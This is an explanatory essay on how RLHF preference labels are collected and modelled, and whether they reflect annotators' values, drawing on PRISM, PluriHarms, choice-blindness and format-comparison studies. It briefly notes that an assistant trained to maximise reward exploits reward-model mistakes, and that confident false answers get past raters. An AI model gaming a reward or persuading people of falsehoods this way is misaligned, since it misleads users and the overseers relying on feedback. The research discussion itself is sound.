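# Preference labels and human values: stated and revealed preferences in AI feedback data

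## What preference labels are and how training uses them

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one response from an AI model is better than another. Companies that build AI assistants collect these judgements from annotators, who may be paid workers, survey participants or ordinary users, and use them to adjust how the assistant answers. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became prominent with OpenAI's InstructGPT model in 2022. RLHF turns the judgements into a training signal, which is useful because most people can say which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. The signal may or may not reflect the values an assistant ought to have.

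Suppose a woman plans to put her savings into a café and asks a chatbot for its opinion of her business plan. She gets two replies. The frank one says that the rent will consume the profit and that she should not sign the lease. The comforting one praises the idea, mentions the rent in passing and wishes her luck. She clicks on the comforting one. The training data now contain her request, the comforting reply marked "chosen" and the frank reply marked "rejected". They do not record whether she chose the comforting reply for its warmth, layout, shorter length or advice, or how long she hesitated. They also do not show which reply she would choose a year later, once the café has prospered or failed.

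The label "chosen" is relative. As Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, the chosen answer is often only the best of the answers shown, and all of them may be wrong.

### What annotators record

In the simplest format, an annotator picks one of two responses, but many interfaces collect more detail. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work with no midpoint. An annotator who sees no difference must still lean one way on the eight-point scale, and may give what survey researchers call a non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it. Some products collect a thumbs up or down on a single reply, and image generators log which of several pictures the user selects.

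With ratings, the annotator scores each response separately, for instance from 1 to 5. A developer can turn ratings into preference labels by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with one that scored lower. Developers also reduce answers on the eight-point scale to "chosen" and "rejected", so a slight preference and a strong one count the same in training.

Annotators usually follow guidelines. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's annotators pages of instructions on how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and buyers of preference data still negotiate detailed guidelines with suppliers. A label may therefore reflect the buyer's rules as much as the annotator's own preferences.

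### From labels to behaviour

RLHF starts from a language model that has learned to predict text and that developers have then tuned on example answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the standard sequence from there:

1. The model generates two or more responses to the same prompt. Developers prefer fresh responses from the model in training, or from a close relative, because each family of models has its own habits of phrasing.
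2. Annotators compare or rate the responses. Where several people have judged the same pair, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority vote.
3. The developer fits a reward model. This is a second model that assigns each response a number, with higher numbers for the responses that annotators tend to choose. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that yields a single score.
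4. The assistant generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the rewards of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

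If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. Suppose A is the comforting reply to the café owner, B is the frank one, and 75 of 100 annotators pick A. Setting the left side to 0.75 gives exp(−(rA − rB)) = 1/3, so the reward gap is ln 3, about 1.10. If 90% picked A, the gap would be ln 9, about 2.20.

Only the gap between two rewards matters. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101.10 and 100, so a high score does not show that a response is good in itself. The formula also implies that if A beats B three times in four, and B beats a third reply C three times in four, then A beats C nine times in ten, whether or not real annotators would choose that way. The same gap of 1.10 can describe either a hundred people who each pick comfort with a probability of three in four, or a group in which seventy-five firmly want comfort and twenty-five firmly want frankness.

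The developer fits the reward model by finding the reward function that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and the fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses in each pair. Any feature that tends to be more common in the preferred responses then gets a positive weight, whatever the annotators had in mind. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset, in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer, probably because it was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious. One label cannot show how much each of these properties mattered; that requires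 many other pairs in which the properties vary separately. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert lists what the reward, a single number, has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

In the fourth step, an assistant trained only to maximise reward will exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. When annotators disagree, τ determines how strongly the assistant favours the majority's choice. In the café case, if the two replies start out equally likely and no others are available, the best solution to the penalised problem gives the comforting reply odds of 3 to the power 1/τ.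 The odds are three to one when τ is 1, the same as among the annotators, and nine to one when τ is 0.5. When τ is 0.1 they are 59,049 to one, so the assistant almost never gives the reply that a quarter of the annotators preferred.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, adjusts the assistant directly to raise the probability of the chosen response in each pair relative to the rejected one. It uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

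### Human labels beside other signals in 2026

When developers first used RLHF on language models, human judgement was the only reliable source of feedback. It now has three competitors.

In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparison. Anthropic documented the earliest large-scale version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In this method, a model reads two responses and picks the one that better fits a set of principles written by people. AI feedback is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that a human preference judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI judgement less than one cent. He also repeats a practitioners' rule of thumb, which nobody has established by measurement, that human labels are noisy but only slightly biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased.

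Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so scoring a response requires no subjective judgment. These checks measure little besides correctness, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the developer must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

Rubrics extend the idea of checking to open questions. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and a judge model decides whether the response meets each one. For essay marking, *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) calculates the reward as the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. A rubric for the café plan might give weight 3 to identifying the problem with the rent, 2 to proposing a next step and 1 to a kind tone. A frank but cold reply that meets the first two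 criteria would get 5/6, while the comforting reply, which meets only the last, would get 1/6. The weights somebody chose for this rubric reverse the woman's own verdict.

Human labels can also be used indirectly, to select a rubric. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, describes a procedure that generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and checks whether each supports the original preference. Annotators no longer score new outputs in such a system, but their earlier choices determine which criteria are kept.

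Large developers appear to mix these signals. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites several recent technical reports in which developers use rubrics, judge models and programmatic checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions human workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, but does not state how much of it came from people. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. In his lecture, he adds that leading laboratories treat their human data as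 a competitive advantage, and that some research favours sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

The safest conclusion is that human labels are no longer the only source of training feedback but still have a role, mainly where no program can check the answer. Such cases include questions of tone, tact and contested opinion, as well as the café owner's request.

### Five things that "preference" can mean

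The same woman can hold several attitudes to the two replies, and the word "preference" is loose enough to cover most of them.

| | What it is | In the café case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | What a person says matters to her, in a survey, a principle or an explanation | "I want honest feedback on my plans." |
| Preference label | A recorded judgement that one response is better than another | She clicks on the comforting reply. |
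| Usage behaviour | What she does with an assistant in ordinary life | She follows the advice or ignores it, and comes back or does not. |
| Considered preference | What she would endorse after reflection, with relevant information and time | After reading the accounts of similar cafés, she would rather have had the frank reply. |
| Value | A standard by which she judges what is good or right, including her own wants | She believes that people owe each other the truth about money. |

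All five may be consistent with each other. In this case, her label conflicts with her stated preference, considered preference and value, and her usage could match either the label or the other three.

Researchers often call preference labels "revealed" preferences, but the same label can count as revealed in one study and stated in another, depending on what it is compared with. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares how important people said qualities such as factual accuracy were in a survey with the ratings the same people later gave to actual responses. In that comparison, the ratings count as behaviour because people are reacting to a response in front of them. Compared with real use, the ratings are hypothetical judgements. An annotator who approves of a reply about a lease usually has no lease to sign, and she is often rating it as part of a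 paid task.

In economics, "revealed preference" refers more narrowly to a set of assumptions that let an observer infer preferences from choices. For that reason, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) call the ratings in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* "contextual preferences" instead.

### The PRISM dataset

Chen and colleagues used the PRISM dataset. Much of the evidence on stated preferences and labels comes from PRISM because it contains both for the same people. To build it, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the online platform Prolific in November and December 2023. They paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

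Each participant first filled in a survey that asked for demographic details, a short description of their values and a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. It also asked how important eight attributes were, including factual accuracy, creativity, safety and whether the model reflects the participant's own values. Participants rated each attribute on a slider scored from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings between 86 and 89. Their ratings varied widely on whether a model should reflect their values, with an average of 54.

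The participants then talked with the models, usually in six conversations: two on any subject, two on something related to their values and two on a topic that divides people in their community. They wrote their own prompts. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The top-rated model continued the conversation and offered two responses at each further turn. Afterwards, participants rated that model's first answer on seven of the survey's attributes and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. They also commented in their own words. This produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored responses.

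The researchers gave participants no definition of a good response, so the ratings reflect the raters' own standards more than most commercial ratings do. They also told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the scores. The limit held only roughly. Chen and colleagues found a median of 57 words in the 29,347 first-turn responses they analysed.

The dataset's creators acknowledge that the sample skews White, Western and educated, that it leaves out people who do not speak English, and that crowdworkers may have different incentives from ordinary users. The models date from 2023, so the rankings of particular systems are out of date, though the link between a person's survey answers and ratings may have changed less. In follow-up work, *PRISM-X* (2026) invited former participants back and tested models tuned to their individual preferences, and *Same Words, Different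 Judgments* (2026) converted a sample of PRISM responses to speech to test whether people rate the same words differently when they hear them.

### The argument from label to value

Liu and colleagues call RLHF the standard framework for aligning language models "with human values", although the data that enter it are comparisons between pairs of responses. Five premises connect the one to the other:

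1. A stable preference lies behind the label. The annotator would give the same verdict on another day, or if the question came in slightly different words.
2. The choice reveals that preference. A slip, a misreading or the design of the screen did not produce the click.
3. The preference agrees with what the annotator says she wants, and with what she would endorse on reflection.
4. The preference represents a value: it expresses a standard that she holds and is more than a passing want.
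5. The annotators are people whose values should count in deciding how the assistant behaves.

Therefore, an assistant that learns to produce the responses annotators choose will embody the values it should.

The argument assumes that training succeeds, meaning that the reward model captures the labels and the assistant follows the reward model. A company that just wants customers to like each answer as they read it needs only the first two premises. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In one of them, annotators only apply the developer's guidelines, so the fifth premise concerns the developer's values rather than the annotators'.

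## Whether there is a stable preference behind a label

The café owner judged her two replies once. A developer could test the first premise, that a stable preference lies behind her label, only by asking her again. The best-known preference datasets rarely record the same person answering the same question twice, so the evidence comes from a few small experiments and from datasets in which some people happened to score the same or similar material more than once.

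### Why an answer may not last

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many of the answers seemed to be non-attitudes, which people without a real opinion gave out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI feedback. One annotator in its data saw a model reply to "Hello" with a friendly offer of help and scored this same exchange 10, 50 and 100, which is hard to explain by any stable preference.

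A person can also have real concerns without having already formed a preference. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher value on the one they had turned down. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking in their heads. They form a "constructed preference" when asked, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind, so a different way of asking can produce a different answer. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a user asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and the model declined to take sides. The same annotator scored this answer 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. A developer can learn something about what the annotator cares about from both of these scores, but not from the scores for "Hello".

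Sometimes each annotator's preference is stable, but annotators understand the question differently. Asked which reply is more helpful, one may look for information and another for emotional support. They would make opposite choices between the café replies, and each would choose the same way again next week. Specialists in psychological testing call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Asking each annotator the same question again does not reveal the problem. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) may contain a case of this, although its annotators judged how similar two responses were, not which was better. The paper reports that they gave stable answers when they saw a pair again after a delay and in reverse order. Yet they agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning,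 with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so each may have had a steady standard of their own.

### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeated judgements in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which annotators score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then compared prompts scored by the same annotator using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, but lowered the threshold to 0.7 for PluriHarms because nobody in that dataset scored the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation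 of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is routine and not caused by a few bad annotators.

Both overall rates are hard to take at face value. In PRISM, the search matched prompts, not responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the participant may have scored the answers differently because they liked one better, which would not be inconsistent. An appendix to the paper repeats the count at the same threshold on a pool of 43,933 pairs and finds a rate of 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included. Since PRISM showed participants up to four answers to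 each opening prompt, much of that pool may consist of different answers to the same prompt.

In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations come from pairs in which the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a 15-point gap between the ratings could be correct. For the pairs they judged equivalent, 29.2% of the observations showed a gap of more than 15 points, which is a fairer measure of inconsistency.

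### The 44 repeated exchanges

The cleanest evidence in PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The annotator's scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by content and by the most likely cause of the difference:

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Error in the task | Real but unsettled view |
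|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

An error in the task means the annotator seems to have misread the response or misused the scale. In one case, a model only repeated the user's words, and the annotator scored the response 47 one time and 1 the other. In the only case of an unsettled view, a model agreed with a user about people who lead insurrections, and the annotator gave the response scores of 63 and 85.

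The pattern in the table is neat partly because of how the researchers sorted the cases. They asked whether anybody could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, so a greeting was almost certain to be classed as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that the sorting required interpretation, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the table cannot show what share of all labels are non-attitudes.

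The timing is also uncertain. Some of the published examples, such as a message of thanks and a suggestion to change the subject, come from the middle of a conversation, when PRISM offered two responses from the same model. Some of the 44 differences may therefore be between identical responses that a participant saw side by side, which would point to arbitrary scoring rather than a change of mind over time.

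Only four of the 44 cases involve moral or political content, and none of the four is a non-attitude, though the paper's abstract describes these failures as common for the value judgements that matter most to AI alignment. Someone who scores "Hello" at random may still have firm views on whether a chatbot should warn her about a lease.

### Different words for the same request

PluriHarms offers a better test of how wording affects judgements on serious matters. It contained seven pairs of similar prompts, and between 90 and 100 annotators scored both prompts in each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent in substance. Both prompts in one pair asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while disabling its safety systems. An annotator scored one version 100 and the other 0.

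Most annotators were more consistent than that. Across the three equivalent pairs, 70.8% of the observations differed by no more than 15 points and 16.7% differed by more than 30. Differences above 30 points made up 24.2% of observations for the reactor prompts and 22.2% for two questions about finding security weaknesses in an app, but only 5.0% for two harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs.

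The two app questions had almost the same average score, 48.2 and 49.3, so individual annotators' swings cancelled each other out. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7. Most of the swing there went in one direction, which matters for training because a developer could not remove it by hiring more annotators. Annotators may also have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts. One mentions "ignoring alarms", while the other refers to maximising power output, which might sound like ordinary engineering. The paper acknowledges that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

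In 7.9% of the observations from the four pairs where one prompt was supposed to be worse, annotators rated the milder prompt more than 15 points worse. The researchers interpret these ratings as non-attitudes, though an annotator with an unusual idea of harm could give the same scores.

### Annotators who do not notice a swap

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when somebody reverses their choice. It adapts a classic 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped them. Johansson's participants noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

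Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After some of the choices, a new page displayed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

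The written reasons suggest that at least some of these people did have a preference. In 69 cases (34.5%), the reason described the response the participant had actually chosen rather than the one on the page, so these people had kept some trace of their choice even though they did not object. In 42 cases (21%), the reason described the swapped response. One participant had picked an answer linking Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for its accuracy. The other 71 reasons given without an objection were too vague to trace to either response.

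A participant can miss a swap because she has forgotten the wording of two unfamiliar texts or trusts the page. She may also notice and decide that complaining is not worth the trouble. Nine participants objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. All of these participants could have had a clear preference when they clicked. The software had also recorded their choice before the swap, so the original label was still accurate. To find out whether the preference was stable, an experimenter would have to show the same pair again and ask for a new choice, which Wu leaves to future work. The 42 reasons participants wrote for the wrong response are the study's best evidence that some choices were loosely held, and they are also relevant to how well people know their own reasons.

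### What unreliable labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. On test pairs with unaltered labels, the accuracy of the smaller, 86-million-parameter model fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the training labels swapped, by 2.5 points with 20% and by 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to the level of guessing.

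The Bradley-Terry model explains why. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer the comforting reply to the café owner, and that somebody then swaps a random fifth of the labels. The comforting reply now wins in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the labels. The reward gap shrinks from 1.10 to ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62, but the comforting reply still has the higher reward. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, so it barely changes. In Wu's smaller model, the average gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. In a larger model, with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%.

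If non-attitudes produce random labels, developers can still use a large dataset that contains many of them. But people are most likely to waver when two responses are close in quality, and errors on those pairs do more damage. When Wu swapped labels only on the closest 30% of pairs, the signal nearly disappeared, whereas swapping the clearest 30% left most of it intact.

A developer might not notice that swapped labels have damaged a reward model. Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The model trained with half its labels swapped picked no better than chance, as judged by a reward model trained on clean labels. Yet the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

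Errors that lean one way are worse than random ones because they can reverse the majority preference. Imagine that 30% of annotators have no opinion about the café replies, and that 60% of the rest prefer the frank one. If the people without an opinion click at random, the frank reply wins 57% of the labels. If they all click on the warmer-looking reply, the frank one wins only 42%. The reward model then learns that comfort is better, and more labels of the same kind would only strengthen that result.

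### Choosing a response and scoring it

Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers gave one answer when they chose between bets and another when they set a value on each. Annotators can also either choose between responses or rate each one, and developers treat the two kinds of data as interchangeable when they turn ratings into preference labels. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the two methods agree on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Some annotators scored each response from 1 to 7, while others picked the better of the two or called them equal. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in about 60% of comparisons.

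That figure, the study's best-known result, makes the conflict look larger than it was. In 45% of all comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In only 14.2% did the two formats favour different responses. When both formats produced a winner, they agreed about two times in three. Different people did the scoring and the choosing, so some of the disagreement came from differences between people.

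Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided that second problem by having 33 graduate students judge the same material in both formats at different times, using 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. A student's verdicts in the two formats matched in 60% of cases. Counting a tie as compatible with either response raises the figure to 88%, and the remaining 12% are outright reversals.

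Students disagreed with themselves across formats about as often as they disagreed with each other in the same format. When two students were each asked to choose the better response, they agreed 59% of the time. The difference is clearer on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises reversals more than ties, which was 0.50 for the same student across formats and 0.40 for two students choosing. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement between students in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scoring and choosing may measure related but different things.

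The feedback format can even change which AI system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both produced by an AI judge, and used each to select responses. People then compared the selected responses with those of a reference model. When they chose between responses, the choice-based system improved on the untuned model by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-based system by 5.3. When they scored the responses instead, the choice-based system improved by 4.3 points and the ratings-based system by 5.0.

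### Weak preferences or no preferences

The most direct test of the first premise is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of them, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

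Economists can explain such results with a random utility model, in which the value a person places on an option varies around an average from one occasion to the next. An option that is slightly better on average is then chosen slightly more often. The Bradley-Terry model can be interpreted as a random utility model. If someone picks her favourite with probability p each time, two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 68% means that p is 0.8. Such a preference is weak, but there is nothing wrong with training on it.

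The same 68% could also arise if participants had a firm preference in 36% of the comparisons and chose at random in the other 64%. Their choices would then agree in 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 68% of cases. A third round of questions would not show which explanation is right, because under both of them participants would make the same choice all three times in 52% of cases. But almost two-thirds of the labels would contain no information under this explanation, while every label would contain a little under the earlier one.

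Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random utility interpretation for constructed preferences. Someone who chooses A in three contexts out of four has a measurable leaning towards A. They object that the model does not separate such leanings from non-attitudes, or from variation that follows wording or the order of presentation, which an assistant should not learn. Defenders of current practice can reply that richer models could estimate how noisy each annotator and each item is. Such models would help, but somebody still has to decide which variation is noise. If annotators find a reactor prompt less alarming when it sounds technical, we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether jargon misled them or they had a reason.

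For some purposes, a developer does not need individual preferences to be stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's judgements on how to place advertisements in AI responses, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the overall preferences in each. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements had a label and 0.966 when they did not, where 1 would be a perfect match. Group preferences can be reproducible even when many individual answers waver. That is enough for a company that wants to know which placement people generally dislike, but not for one that wants to tune an assistant to a particular person. High reliability also does not rule out a bias that most annotators share, because the bias would appear in both halves.

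Inconsistent labels could also come from annotators not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, which makes carelessness less likely to explain the whole effect. But a person can pass a check and still move a slider carelessly when scoring a greeting, and having no opinion is a reason to stop paying attention. Better pay or clearer instructions might reduce carelessness, but they cannot give annotators an opinion.

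The small samples are a more serious weakness. The retest had ten participants, Wu's experiment had 50, and the wording test used seven pairs of prompts. Wu's participants were online crowdworkers, and Dsouza and Kovatchev's were students, so rates among professional annotators may differ.

Across the studies, annotators are more consistent when one response is clearly better. The retest result for "much better" fits this pattern, as does Bansal and colleagues' finding that when the two formats agreed on a winner, its average lead was 1.58 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.28 when they favoured different responses. The first premise is therefore safest for comparisons such as a correct answer against a wrong one, and weakest for close calls. Close calls may well become more common as models improve, because both responses in a pair often come from the same model.

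### Whether consistent annotators are more correct

A developer might want to discard labels from unreliable annotators. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency another way. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's scores. Most annotators had a ratio below 1, meaning that their scores varied less within a theme than across random sets of prompts.

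The annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the annotators with above-median ratios. To see how this affected verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote, counting a score above 50 as "harmful". They compared draws from all the annotators with draws from each half.

However, the ratio is a questionable measure of inconsistency, because a theme can contain both mild and appalling prompts. An annotator who scores one 20 and the other 95 has more scattered scores than one who gives both 90, but may be the better judge. The flips are also hard to interpret. The paper's appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, but doesn't explain how these numbers yield 18.6%. It also doesn't include a comparison with a randomly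 chosen half, which would show how many verdicts flip merely because a prompt is near the borderline.

A perfect measure of consistency would not show which annotators are right. Someone who always picks the longer response is consistent, and so is someone who considers every chemistry question dangerous. But an annotator who looks up commercial rents between two sessions has a good reason to change her verdict on the café replies. Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid label, and they leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

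PluriHarms calls the less consistent annotators "more permissive", which is true relative to the others. It has no independent standard of harm, so it cannot show whether those annotators are too lenient or the others too strict. A developer who removed the more permissive annotators would probably get an assistant that refuses more requests. That may be the right policy, but the developer would have adopted it while cleaning the data, without deciding how cautious the assistant should be.

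## When a choice is evidence of what someone wants

Suppose the café owner does have a stable preference between the two kinds of reply. The second premise is that her click reveals it. Economists have argued about a similar inference since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone. Nobody can directly measure a shopper's satisfaction with her groceries, but anyone can observe what she buys and at what prices. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, Samuelson's theory treats the purchase as revealing that she prefers the one she bought.

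### The weak axiom

The inference works only if choices are consistent. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who chooses A when B is available never chooses B when A is available. Two annotators who see the café replies, first as a pair and then with an evasive third reply added, might choose as follows:

| Replies on offer | First annotator | Second annotator |
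|---|---|---|
| Comforting, frank | Comforting | Comforting |
| Comforting, frank, evasive | Comforting | Frank |

The first annotator satisfies the axiom, but the second violates it because she picks the comforting reply the first time and the frank one the second, although both are available each time.

Preference labels suit this theory better than shopping does in one respect, because annotation software records every response on the screen, whereas an economist rarely knows which alternatives a shopper considered. But if annotators see only pairs, they can violate the weak axiom only by choosing differently when they see the same pair again, and most datasets ask an annotator about each pair only once. An annotator can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without violating the weak axiom. Economists use a stronger axiom to rule out such cycles. If someone's choices contain no cycles,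 a single ranking can account for all of them.

### The guest who leaves the largest slice

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, criticised the theory in a series of articles from 1973 onwards. One of his examples is a dinner guest who likes cake and has good manners. She takes the small slice when offered small and medium, but the medium slice when offered small, medium and large. She has now chosen small over medium and medium over small, which violates the weak axiom. Yet she is following a simple rule, which is to take as much cake as she can without taking the biggest piece. In another version, a guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two.

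Sen argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or the norms she follows. An observer who knew only the guest's choices might wrongly conclude that she cannot make up her mind, or that she doesn't much like cake.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the options were wrongly described. "The last apple" and "an apple when another remains" are different things, so a guest who declines one and takes the other is consistent. But any behaviour can be made consistent by describing the options in enough detail. In 1991 the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting this by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. But applying this rule requires a judgement about what is rational, which the observer cannot get from the choices.

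An annotator asked to pick the funnier of a mild joke and a rude one may pick the mild one because approving rude material in a paid task feels improper. If the software adds an obscene third joke, she may find the rude one respectable enough to choose. The Bradley-Terry model gives each joke a single reward regardless of the other options, so it would treat her reversal as noise.

### Wanting the truth and choosing a falsehood

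Romeo drinks poison when he could have run away with Juliet because he believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to life with her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has objected to revealed preference theory because people choose according to both what they want and what they believe, so an observer can infer wants from choices only by assuming something about beliefs.

The same problem arises with an annotator who cares only about truth. Suppose she compares response A, which is fluent but false, with response B, which is hesitant but true. She thinks A is 80% likely to be true and B 60%, so she picks A. The reward model then learns to favour whatever made A convincing, even though she would have rejected A if she had known the facts.

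Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone has this effect. They told several language models of the time to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the annotators. One group of crowdworkers then checked the responses for particular kinds of error, including factual mistakes, for which they were told to consult Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves. Leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer, these were the shares found to contain a factual error:

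| Instruction to the model | According to the crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the responses where the researchers found the most. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased. The 300 examples also covered five kinds of instruction, so each figure in the last column comes from a few dozen responses. Even so, the gap for authoritative responses is too wide to be explained by small samples alone.

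A separate group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered such scores much less than refusals did. The raters may have missed the errors, or they may care little about truth. The regression that produced this result cannot distinguish the two explanations.

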